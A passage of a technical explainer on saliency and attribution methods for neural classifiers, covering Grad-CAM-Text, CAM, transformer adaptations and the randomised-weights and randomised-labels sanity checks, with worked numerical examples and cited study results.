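Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni avoided this problem in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* by starting from the pooled values. Each pooled value $v_k$ comes from one n-gram, $N_k$. Their method, Grad-CAM-Text, has three steps:

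1. Compute the effect of each filter on the score of class $c$. This is the derivative of the class score with respect to the pooled value, with negative derivatives set to zero, times the pooled value itself:

$$E_{c,k}=\max\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial v_k},\,0\right)\times v_k$$

2. Give each word $w_i$ the sum of the effects of all filters whose n-gram contains it:

$$E_{c,w_i}=\sum_k E_{c,k}\;\mathbb{I}[w_i\in N_k]$$

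The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the word is in the n-gram and 0 otherwise.

3. Add up the word scores within each n-gram that at least one filter picked out, and select the n-grams with the highest totals that do not overlap.

The selected n-grams are the evidence for the class. To find counter-evidence, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni replace the maximum in step 1 with a minimum and take the absolute value, so only filters with a negative derivative contribute.

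Step 3 favours long n-grams. If no other filter picks out the same words, a two-word filter with an effect of 3 gives each word a score of 3, for a total of 6. A four-word filter with an effect of only 2 totals 8 and ranks higher. The filter effects from step 1 are therefore better than the totals for ranking n-grams by their effect on the network.

As with HiResCAM, the filter effects are guaranteed to be exact contributions to the class score only when a single dense layer follows.

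### Why plain Grad-CAM goes wrong under max pooling

An invented example shows the difference between the two methods. The text is "a truly great film though", and the class is "positive review". Two filters each span two words. One responds to praise, and the derivative of the class score with respect to its pooled value is 1.5. The other responds to reservations, and its derivative is −0.5.

| | a truly | truly great | great film | film though |
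|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise filter | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Reservation filter | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Plain Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (filter effects) | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

Max pooling passes on the 2.0 from "truly great" and the 1.0 from "film though". In each feature map the gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the maximum. Plain Grad-CAM averages it over the four positions, which gives weights of $1.5/4=0.375$ and $-0.5/4=-0.125$. It then applies these weights to the whole of each map. For "great film" the result is

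$$0.375\times1.8-0.125\times0.5\approx0.61$$

and for "film though" it is −0.125, which the ReLU sets to zero.

On a heatmap, "great film" would appear at 82% of full brightness, although pooling discarded both of its values. Its value of 1.8 could be anything from 0 to just under 2.0 without changing the class score. Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) note in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* that only the window with the maximum value affects the output of a similar network. Accordingly, Grad-CAM-Text gives $1.5\times2.0=3.0$ to "truly great" as evidence for the class, $0.5\times1.0=0.5$ to "film though" as evidence against it, and nothing to the other bigrams.

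The error is systematic because the average gradient of a map under max pooling is always the derivative at the pooled value divided by the number of positions. Grad-CAM would use these same weights for a network that averages each feature map, so plain Grad-CAM explains the max-pooling network as if it pooled by averaging.

HiResCAM, which multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell, also gets the example right, with values of 0, 3.0, 0 and −0.5 before the ReLU. It differs from Grad-CAM-Text when two filters select the same n-gram but their contributions have opposite signs. With contributions of +3.0 and −2.5, HiResCAM would give the n-gram a net score of 0.5, while Grad-CAM-Text would list it twice, as evidence with an effect of 3.0 and as counter-evidence with an effect of 2.5.

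Grad-CAM-Text can still disagree with a removal test. If the praise filter's value for "truly great" fell to zero and nothing else changed, the pooled value would come from "great film" instead. It would drop from 2.0 to 1.8, and the class score would fall by only 0.3. Grad-CAM-Text shows which words supplied the score, while occlusion and LIME show how far the score falls without them. These results can differ widely in repetitive texts, as reviews often are, even when both are correct.

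### What text filters detect

Every filter passes an n-gram forward, even if nothing in the text matches its pattern well. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, call an n-gram "deliberate" if its filter scored it highly and "accidental" if it was selected only because every other n-gram scored lower. To separate the two, they set a threshold for each filter such that at least 75% of the pooled values above it came from texts that the network assigned to the class the filter supports. They replaced every pooled value below its threshold with zero. On film reviews, this removed about 44% of the values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values without harming the network's performance.

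Grad-CAM-Text has no such threshold, so an accidental n-gram with a positive value and a positive derivative counts as evidence, and the small effects of many filters add up in the word scores. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, a favourable product review contains the words "fits perfectly", and a filter that supports the negative class picked out this phrase. Grad-CAM-Text could report it as evidence against the positive class. The threshold would remove it, but the method of Jacovi and colleagues requires a network with a single dense layer. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni could not test that method because their network had an additional hidden layer.

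Grad-CAM-Text also gives every word in an n-gram the same share of a filter's effect. Jacovi and colleagues divide the filter's value more precisely. Each word occupies one slot of the filter, and the value (apart from the bias) is the sum of the slot scores. For "poorly designed junk", one filter's value was 7.31, to which "poorly" contributed 5.47, "designed" 0.97 and "junk" 0.87. Multiplying these slot scores by the derivative would split the effect among the words with no further approximation.

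Negation is harder to explain. A filter trained on electronics reviews gave "is surprisingly good" a value of 9.42 but "is not good" only 1.70, because "not" in the middle slot contributed −3.4. A word like this works by keeping the filter's value low. If max pooling then selects another n-gram, any method that starts from the pooled n-grams will leave "not" out of the explanation, even though it is why the filter did not respond to "good".

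Filters are not always consistent in what they detect. One filter trained on Yelp reviews responded to phrases such as "was super intriguing" and also to phrases beginning with "go wrong". Both fit a filter for positive reviews, because "go wrong" mostly occurs in "can't go wrong" in this dataset. A reader who sees only the highlighted n-gram could mistake this sensible evidence for an error.

### A signed map for networks that average

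The original CAM method works unchanged on a text network that averages its feature maps. *Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news* (Guélorget, Icard and colleagues, 2021) uses it to explain a classifier that labels news articles as biased or legitimate. The network has three convolutional layers with 128 filters each, and every filter spans five tokens (words or punctuation marks). Padding at the edges keeps each feature map as long as the text, so there is one cell per token. The convolutional layers are followed by global average pooling and a single dense layer, so each token's score is the value of the CAM map at its position. CAM applies no ReLU to this map, so tokens that count against the class keep their negative scores. Guélorget and colleagues mention that CAM can also be used with global max pooling, but the token scores would then not account exactly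 for the class score, for the reason shown in the example above.

Each token's score also depends on the tokens around it. With three layers of five-token filters, each cell depends on 13 tokens, the one that receives the score and six on either side. Guélorget and colleagues therefore describe the score as the contribution of a token and its near context.

The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.955 on held-out articles (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Guélorget and colleagues averaged the token scores for each adjective and adverb over all its occurrences. Among the strongest signs of bias were "disgusting" (61.5), "idiotic" (40.9) and "blatantly" (33.9), which fits their hypothesis that subjective language marks fake news. But "sociable", which occurred only 32 times, had the highest score, 80.4. The names "Carly" and "Emily", which the software had mislabeled as an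 adjective and an adverb, had the lowest. These three scores look more like quirks of the websites the articles came from than signs of bias or honesty. If the maps are faithful, as they may well be, the classifier relies partly on shortcuts. A ReLU would have hidden the names in a map for "biased".

### The 2019 study with human participants

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared Grad-CAM-Text with eight other methods by asking people to use the explanations. Their networks had 50 filters for each width of two, three and four words, followed by a hidden layer of 150 units and the output layer. They trained one network to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and another to classify abstracts of scientific articles as computer science, mathematics or physics. The F1 scores were 0.90 and 0.94, respectively.

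They also needed a worse network for each dataset. For the reviews, they stopped training after one pass through the data instead of eight, which lowered F1 to 0.81. For the abstracts, they trained on one narrow topic per subject, such as quantum physics for physics, and F1 fell to 0.85.

Two of the nine methods were baselines that picked words or n-grams at random. LIME scored single words. LRP and DeepLIFT each had a word version and an n-gram version. DeepLIFT resembles LRP but passes back the difference between the output and the output for a blank input. The other two methods were Grad-CAM-Text and one that trained decision trees to imitate the network's dense layers and took the n-grams that the trees used as evidence.

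Participants did three tasks:

- **Exposing the worse network.** They saw a text that both networks had assigned to the same class, with up to three pieces of evidence highlighted for each network, and chose the more reasonable network.
- **Justifying a prediction.** They saw only the evidence for a prediction made with a probability above 0.9, and guessed the class. An answer counted as correct if it matched the network's prediction, even where the network was wrong.
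- **Investigating an uncertain prediction.** They saw the predicted class, the probabilities (none above 0.7), and evidence and counter-evidence, but not the text, and guessed the true class.

A correct answer earned 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. In the first two tasks, participants could also state no preference, which scored 0. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified, so the nine methods required 900 questions per dataset. Three online workers answered each question about reviews, and one graduate or postgraduate student in a related subject answered each question about abstracts. There were 367 participants for the reviews and 121 for the abstracts.

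| Method | Exposing: reviews | Exposing: abstracts | Justifying: reviews | Justifying: abstracts | Uncertain: reviews | Uncertain: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
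| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

Grad-CAM-Text did well at justifying predictions. It scored 0.65 on the reviews, not significantly below LIME's 0.69, but 0.53 on the abstracts, clearly below LIME's 0.70. On misclassified reviews, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.66 and the n-gram version of LRP only 0.08, so the evidence from Grad-CAM-Text led people to the network's answer even when that answer was wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that Grad-CAM-Text inherits Grad-CAM's ability to distinguish between classes.

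This falls short of showing faithfulness, because a method can score highly by picking words that people associate with the predicted class, whether or not the network relied on them. The decision trees come close to doing this, since they select evidence by its correlation with a class, and they scored almost as well as Grad-CAM-Text. The format of an explanation also affects its score. On the abstracts, random n-grams beat the word version of LRP, probably because a phrase tells the reader more than a single word.

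The methods did poorly at exposing the worse network, which is closer to what an auditor would want from an explanation. On the reviews, Grad-CAM-Text had the highest score, but at 0.07 it was not significantly better than the random baselines, and neither was any other method. The workers hardly agreed with one another. On the abstracts, Grad-CAM-Text scored −0.03. The task itself may partly explain these results, since participants tended to prefer whichever network had more text highlighted.

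The explanations did little to help with uncertain predictions. Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.51 on reviews that the network had classified correctly and −0.42 on misclassified ones, while random words scored 0.53 and −0.43. People seem to have accepted the displayed prediction regardless of the evidence shown with it.

The network rated one of the reviews positive with a probability of 0.514, and Grad-CAM-Text listed "comfortably in my hand" as evidence. But the customer had written that the handles *didn't* fit comfortably. If the network did rely on these four words, the explanation is faithful and reveals that the network misinterpreted the sentence. However, a reader who sees only the fragment would think the positive rating was justified.

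### Adaptations to transformer classifiers

Transformers have no convolutional feature maps. They keep one vector per token (a word or part of a word), and every layer mixes information from the other vectors into each one in proportion to attention weights. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "slow" also contains information about the rest of the sentence, so it corresponds much less closely to that word than a filter's value does to its n-gram.

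*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) describes AttCAT as the first adaptation of Grad-CAM to transformer text classifiers. AttCAT (Qiang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) multiplies each token's vector, element by element, by the gradient of the class score with respect to that vector, then weights the result by attention and sums it over all layers. It leaves out the averaging over positions and the ReLU, which makes its core closer to HiResCAM than to Grad-CAM. Grad-SAM instead multiplies the attention weights by their own gradients, after setting negative gradients to zero, according to *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025).

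Han and colleagues found that AttCAT can miss obvious evidence. For example, it failed to mark "slow" as important in the review "It is very slow.", which the BERT model classified as negative. They attribute this to parts of the token vectors that are unrelated to the class. Their own method first subtracts the vectors of reference texts for which the model gives the class a probability below 0.001.

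The methods were tested on four datasets by removing the tokens each method scored highest and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. The figures are average drops over different amounts of removal, and higher is better.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.312 | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.266 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
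| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

Contrast-CAT's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because it computes maps with up to 30 reference texts and discards the maps that do badly in a deletion test, which is much the same criterion as the evaluation uses. Grad-SAM and AttCAT are both adaptations of Grad-CAM, but Grad-SAM scores low and the two differ by a factor of two on some datasets, so evidence about one adaptation is not a reliable guide to another.

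For models that generate text, Huang and Chan (2026) propose Grad-ELLM in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The method explains the score of the next token. In each layer, the attention output at the last position is a sum of vectors, one per earlier token, each multiplied by its attention weight. Grad-ELLM multiplies each term by the gradient of the score and applies a ReLU. With the actual attention weights, the terms before the ReLU would add up exactly to the gradient times the attention output. Huang and Chan use smoother weights because the actual ones concentrate on very few tokens, so the terms no longer add up exactly.

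Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on versions of Llama and Mistral, using classification and free text generation. When they blanked out words at random, with important words more likely to be removed, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models. It beat the runner-up by 0.919 to 0.887 on one model, but by only 0.520 to 0.517 on the other, where random importance scores reached 0.499. When they kept the important words instead, gradient times input did better than Grad-ELLM on both models. They also found that methods could do well on an earlier version of these measures simply by giving high scores to many words.

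Researchers have not settled on what to treat as the feature map in a transformer. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or close relatives to image transformers, and found that most do not fully describe how they adapted it. Their taxonomy lists six places in a single transformer block that the feature map could come from, including the attention weights and the token vectors before or after the block's later steps. Each choice changes what the heatmap means. Text transformers consist of the same kinds of block, so readers cannot tell what a Grad-CAM heatmap means there either unless the researchers state the layer, the quantity they used as the feature map, and how they combined the scores across attention heads and layers.

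## Running the randomised-weights and randomised-labels tests

Adebayo and colleagues derived both tests from the requirement that a saliency map meant to reveal something about a network must depend on that network. Suppose a developer suspects that a classifier recognises pneumonia by a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, and computes saliency maps to find out. If the saliency method produces the same maps for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, the maps can't show whether the trained network uses the label, even if they look sensible.

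The randomised-weights test (formally the model parameter randomisation test) compares a trained network's maps before and after some or all of its weights are randomised. The randomised-labels test (the data randomisation test) compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of one trained on shuffled labels. A method fails either test if its maps stay the same. Passing shows that the maps depend on the network, but they may still be wrong.

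### Replacing the weights

The weights test needs a trained network and a fixed set of images:

1. Compute and store the saliency map of each image for a chosen class.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, such as those a network starts with before training. Replace the biases and any other learned values in that layer too.
3. Compute the maps again for the same images and the same class.
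4. Measure how similar each new map is to the stored one.
5. Move to the next layer down and repeat steps 2 to 4, keeping all earlier replacements, until no trained weights remain.
6. Start again with new random values, and report the spread of the results as well as the average.

This version is called cascading randomisation. In its last round, every weight is random. This is full randomisation, which can also be run alone. In layer-by-layer randomisation, the tester randomises one layer at a time, restoring its trained weights before moving to the next.

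The first rounds of the cascade are the most informative. The final layer determines which evidence counts for which class, so Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) argue in *When Explanations Lie* that a method that ignores this layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully. Full randomisation alone can miss this fault, because a map that depends only on the early layers will still change when all the weights do. Layer-by-layer randomisation shows which layers a map depends on, but one random layer may barely alter the network. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with a ResNet-34, where skip connections carry values around each layer. The class scores are therefore worth recording along with the maps.

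Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and got the same results with a uniform distribution. Their largest network, Inception v3, consists of blocks that each contain filters of several sizes. They randomised it one block at a time, in 17 steps.

### Why one random draw is not enough

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one dense layer, the first step of the cascade randomises the weights Grad-CAM uses to sum the last convolutional layer's feature maps, but leaves the maps themselves unchanged. Suppose there are two feature maps of four cells each, with trained weights of 1 and −1. The table shows the weighted sums before the ReLU, for the trained weights and for two random draws.

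| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained weights (1, −1) | 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Random weights (−0.5, 0.8) | −2 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Random weights (0.6, 0.3) | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The weights (−0.5, 0.8) reverse the ranking of the cells, so the rank correlation with the trained map is −1. The weights (0.6, 0.3) leave the ranking unchanged, so the correlation is +1. A tester who drew the second pair would conclude that Grad-CAM ignores the weights, although the method and the network are the same in both cases.

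Neither result is unusual. With random weights $a$ and $b$, the four cells have the values $4a$, $3a+b$, $a+2b$ and $3b$. From left to right, each cell exceeds the next by $a-b$, $2a-b$ and $a-b$. The ranking stays the same if all these differences are positive and reverses if all are negative. If $a$ and $b$ are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, each of these outcomes happens about 45% of the time. The average correlation over many draws is zero, but a single draw gives +1 or −1 about nine times out of ten.

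Real networks have hundreds or thousands of feature maps in the last layer, so such extreme results should be rarer. But a single draw still can't show whether a high or low correlation is typical.

In this example, both random weights are negative in a quarter of draws. Every cell is then negative, and the ReLU turns the map blank. A blank map has no ranking, so the rank correlation is undefined. Testers need to decide in advance how to treat blank maps and report how many there were, because silently dropping them would distort the average.

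### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures:

- **Spearman rank correlation of the signed values.** This compares the order of the pixels from the most negative to the most positive. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.
- **Spearman rank correlation of the absolute values.** This ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class and compares only the strength of its score.
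- **SSIM, the structural similarity index.** This compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in a small window that moves across both maps.
- **Correlation of histograms of oriented gradients (HOG).** This records the directions in which brightness changes within each square of 16 by 16 pixels, and correlates the two records. "Gradient" here means a change of brightness across the map and has nothing to do with the class score.

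They used SSIM and HOG only on ImageNet photographs, because these measures suit natural images.

The sign can determine the test result. Suppose a method multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their gradients are 2, −1, 1 and −2 in the trained network and −1, 1, −1 and 1 in the random one.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
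| Trained map | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Random map | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

The absolute values have the same order in both maps, so their rank correlation is 1, while the signed values have opposite orders and a correlation of −1. Whatever the network has learned, the black pixels stay at zero and the brightest pixel has the largest absolute value in both maps. The two correlations are identical for Grad-CAM because its ReLU leaves no negative values.

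Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps with random noise to find out what counts as a low score. On 50 ImageNet images, the average similarity between a gradient map and a noise map was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. Results were similar for integrated gradients and gradient times input. For these finely speckled maps, a score near zero means that the two maps are unrelated. But this comparison did not include smooth maps such as Grad-CAM's, and unrelated smooth maps may score much higher.

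### Shuffling the labels

The labels test removes the connection between images and classes before training:

1. Take the training set and shuffle its labels, so that each image receives a label at random.
2. Train a new network of the same design on the shuffled set until it fits the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues required a training accuracy above 95%.
3. Check that accuracy on test images with true labels is no better than guessing.
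4. Compute maps for the same test images and the same class with this network and with one that learned from the true labels.
5. Compare the two maps of each image, with the same measures as before.

A network can reach 95% accuracy on shuffled labels only by memorising them, because the features that images of a class share no longer predict the label. One picture of a trouser may be labelled "bag" and the next "sandal". If this network's saliency map for "trouser" still shows the same neat trouser, the saliency method is not showing what the network learned about trousers.

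Reaching 95% training accuracy ensures that both networks have fitted their training data and differ in what they had to learn. If training on the shuffled labels stopped early, the network might have learned almost nothing, and the comparison would largely repeat the test with random weights.

The randomised-labels test takes far more compute than the randomised-weights test because it requires training a network from scratch. Its result also combines the effect of the labels with the effect of the starting weights, since networks that start from different random weights can end up with different maps even if both learn from the true labels. Training a second network on the true labels shows how large the effect of the starting weights is.

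### The 2018 results

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weights test on three types of network: Inception v3 pretrained on ImageNet, a small convolutional network, and a network with only dense layers. The two smaller types were trained on either MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion MNIST (items of clothing), both of which contain greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels in ten classes. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2% test accuracy and the dense one 98.7%. They ran the labels test only on the two smaller types.

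| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes as soon as the top layers are random | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, but SSIM on ImageNet stays high | Map changes and becomes more fragmented | Pass |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signed rank correlation drops to about zero, but the object stays visible | The digit stays visible | Mixed |
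| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes while the higher layers are randomised | Map hardly changes | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Map hardly changes while the higher layers are randomised | Map hardly changes | Fail |

SmoothGrad maps also changed. Layer-by-layer randomisation gave much the same picture as the cascade.

The mixed results for gradient times input and integrated gradients come from multiplying by the image. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights, and the maps still scored as similar to the originals on absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG. Only the signed rank correlation showed how much had changed. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the cause by multiplying a fixed image by random numbers in place of gradients, which also gave maps that resembled the image. *A Simple Saliency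 Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) contains a similar example from the labels test, where the gradient-times-input map of a handwritten 3 still shows the 3 after the model has been trained on random labels.

Guided backpropagation clearly fails, but the 2018 paper exaggerated how badly. Sixt and colleagues noticed that their own maps looked different and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were random. The bug may have contributed to one of the paper's most striking illustrations, in which guided backpropagation gives almost indistinguishable maps of an X-ray for a trained network and for one with completely random weights.

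Guided backpropagation fails the randomised-weights test even when the code works. Sixt and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from the top down and found that the guided backpropagation map stayed the same when the last dense layer was random. Over 200 images, its SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers were also random. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) also reports that guided backpropagation maps remain similar after much of the network is randomised, while SSIM drops by more than 0.4 for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

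### Grad-CAM's high SSIM on ImageNet

Grad-CAM appeared to fail on SSIM, one of the four measures. As Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 on ImageNet, the SSIM for Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed at the top of the range, so this measure alone would put all three methods in the same group. The conclusion that Grad-CAM passed therefore has to rest on the other measures and on how the maps look.

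The smoothness of Grad-CAM maps may explain the high scores. For a small window at the same place in maps $A$ and $B$, Binder and colleagues give the formula as

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{C_1+2\,m_A m_B}{C_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{C_2+2\,v_{AB}}{C_2+v_A+v_B}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average values in the window, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the variances, and $v_{AB}$ is the covariance, which is positive where the two maps rise and fall together. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. *DSSIM* (2022) gives the usual constants as $C_1=(0.01L)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible values. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, $C_2$ is 0.0009.

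If both windows are flat, the variances and the covariance are zero and the second factor is $C_2/C_2=1$. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) illustrates this with a black and a white image, which still get the maximum for contrast and structure. Enlarged Grad-CAM maps are close to this case because they hardly vary within the 5-pixel-wide SSIM window that Adebayo and colleagues used. The last convolutional layer of Inception v3 has 8 by 8 cells for an image 299 pixels wide, so each cell covers about 37 pixels in each direction.

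Suppose the value changes by 0.2 from one cell to the next. Interpolation spreads this change over 37 pixels, which gives a variance of about 0.000057 within the window. If two such maps have unrelated slopes, with a covariance of zero, the second factor is

$$\frac{0.0009}{0.000057+0.000057+0.0009}\approx0.89$$

Even if one map rises exactly where the other falls, the factor is 0.77. For two unrelated speckled maps with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance is 0.04 and the factor is about 0.01. SSIM can therefore drop almost to zero for a gradient map while staying high for a Grad-CAM map that has changed just as much. The ReLU adds to the effect, because SSIM is 1 wherever both maps are zero.

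This explanation is inferred from the formula rather than measured, and it is incomplete. The brightness factor still lowers the score when a highlight moves to another part of the image. If one map has the value 0.5 in a window and the other has 0, that factor is 0.0004. Smoothness can therefore produce a high SSIM only if the maps before and after randomisation are similarly bright in most places. Grad-CAM also does not always score high. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* reports a clear drop in Grad-CAM's SSIM on three networks.

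To judge whether an SSIM score is high, one can compare it with the SSIM between Grad-CAM maps of different images. If unrelated maps score 0.8, a score of 0.8 after randomisation does not show that the map stayed similar to the original. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* set a lower reference of this type for its correlations by comparing each Grad-CAM map of a cattle photograph with the map of a different image of the same class.

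### The thin evidence from shuffled labels

The evidence that Grad-CAM passes the randomised-labels test is much narrower than the evidence that it passes the randomised-weights test. Grad-CAM needs feature maps, so it cannot run on the network with only dense layers, and Adebayo and colleagues didn't retrain Inception v3 on shuffled labels. That leaves a small network with two convolutional layers, used on greyscale images of digits and clothes. For Grad-CAM, they report only that its maps change and become more fragmented.

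The network also has max pooling and two dense layers after its last convolutional layer, so average gradients are not guaranteed to be the right weights for Grad-CAM, even when the network is trained on true labels. The images are simple. Each shows a digit that fills much of the frame on a black background, with no second object that the map could highlight by mistake. The 2018 experiment did not test whether Grad-CAM would respond as clearly to shuffled labels in a deep network on photographs or medical scans.

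Later papers have often repeated the labels test on the same small scale. *GAM* (2021), which presents another method that combines feature maps and gradients, ran the weights test on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but used MNIST and LeNet-5, a small network, for the labels test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also used MNIST when it shuffled labels to test integrated gradients.

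### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no training data or classifier, so its output stays the same when a network's weights or labels change. Adebayo and colleagues found that this output looks strikingly like the maps of some saliency methods. When they blacked out everything in an image except its edges, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps much like those for the full image.

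The resemblance matters because an edge detector would outline a dog even if the network had classified the image as "car". A person who already believes that the network relies on the dog will take the outline as confirmation.

To see how a network can produce edges without having learned anything, Adebayo and colleagues worked through a very simple one. It applies a single filter of 3 by 3 weights to a greyscale image, then a ReLU, and adds up all the results to get the score $S$. The gradient at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

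$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU let the value through and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area such as a clear sky, the filter gives the same value everywhere, so all nine values of $a$ are equal. The gradient is then the same at every pixel, either zero or the sum of the weights. Near an edge some positions pass the ReLU and others don't, and the gradient changes. The edge becomes visible in the map even if the filter is random.

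Even the plain gradient, which passes the tests on deeper networks, behaves like an edge detector here. In a linear model, by contrast, the gradient map is the weights, so random weights give noise. The edges come from the convolution and the ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

### Why guided backpropagation fails

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) show in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. This happens because the normal backward pass through a ReLU keeps only filters that responded positively to a patch of the image, and guided backpropagation also blocks all negative gradients.

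A small example shows the effect. Suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and eight random filters point in eight evenly spaced directions. Three of them respond positively: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Let the random layers above send back gradients of 1, −1 and 0.5 to these filters. The plain gradient adds up the filters with these weights:

$$1\cdot(1,\,0)-1\cdot(0.71,\,0.71)+0.5\cdot(0.71,\,-0.71)\approx(0.65,\,-1.06)$$

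This looks nothing like the patch. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1:

$$1\cdot(1,\,0)+0.5\cdot(0.71,\,-0.71)\approx(1.35,\,-0.35)$$

The result points in nearly the same direction as the patch (1, 0), because all the filters that responded positively lie on the patch's side and are added with positive weights. With more filters, the deviations to either side cancel out. Other random gradients would change the details but not the general direction, so the layers above have little influence on the map.

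Nie and colleagues analyse a network with one convolutional layer, one dense layer and normally distributed random weights. They prove that as the number of filters grows, the guided backpropagation map approaches the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain, while the plain gradient map approaches random noise.

Small filters make the reconstruction much easier, because a patch has far fewer pixels than the whole image. By their estimate, about a thousand filters are enough to recover patches of 3 by 3 colour pixels with an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a dense network with 70,000 hidden units.

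Trained weights are not random, so the reconstruction becomes selective. First-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out. Later convolutional layers filter out more of the background. In VGG-16, however, the units of the first dense layer all send back almost the same picture, because their weights have very similar distributions. Any positively weighted sum of these pictures looks roughly the same, so the map is nearly identical for every class.

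Nie and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images by comparing the maps for two randomly chosen classes of the same image. Plain gradient maps differed far more between the two classes than guided backpropagation maps did. They also imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. This changed the gradient map considerably but hardly changed the guided backpropagation map.

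In the experiment most relevant to the weights test, VGG-16 kept its trained weights up to a certain layer, and all the layers above were randomised. With trained convolutional layers, randomising the dense layers barely changed the guided backpropagation map. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. Guided backpropagation therefore depends mainly on the network's early layers, which detect simple patterns. It fails the test because its maps depend very little on the layers that turn those patterns into a decision.

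Some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) fail for a different reason, which Sixt and colleagues describe. These variants pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries. Multiplying by many such matrices tends to pull all starting points towards the same direction. For example, start with (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "cat", and multiply three times by

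$$\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3\\1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}$$

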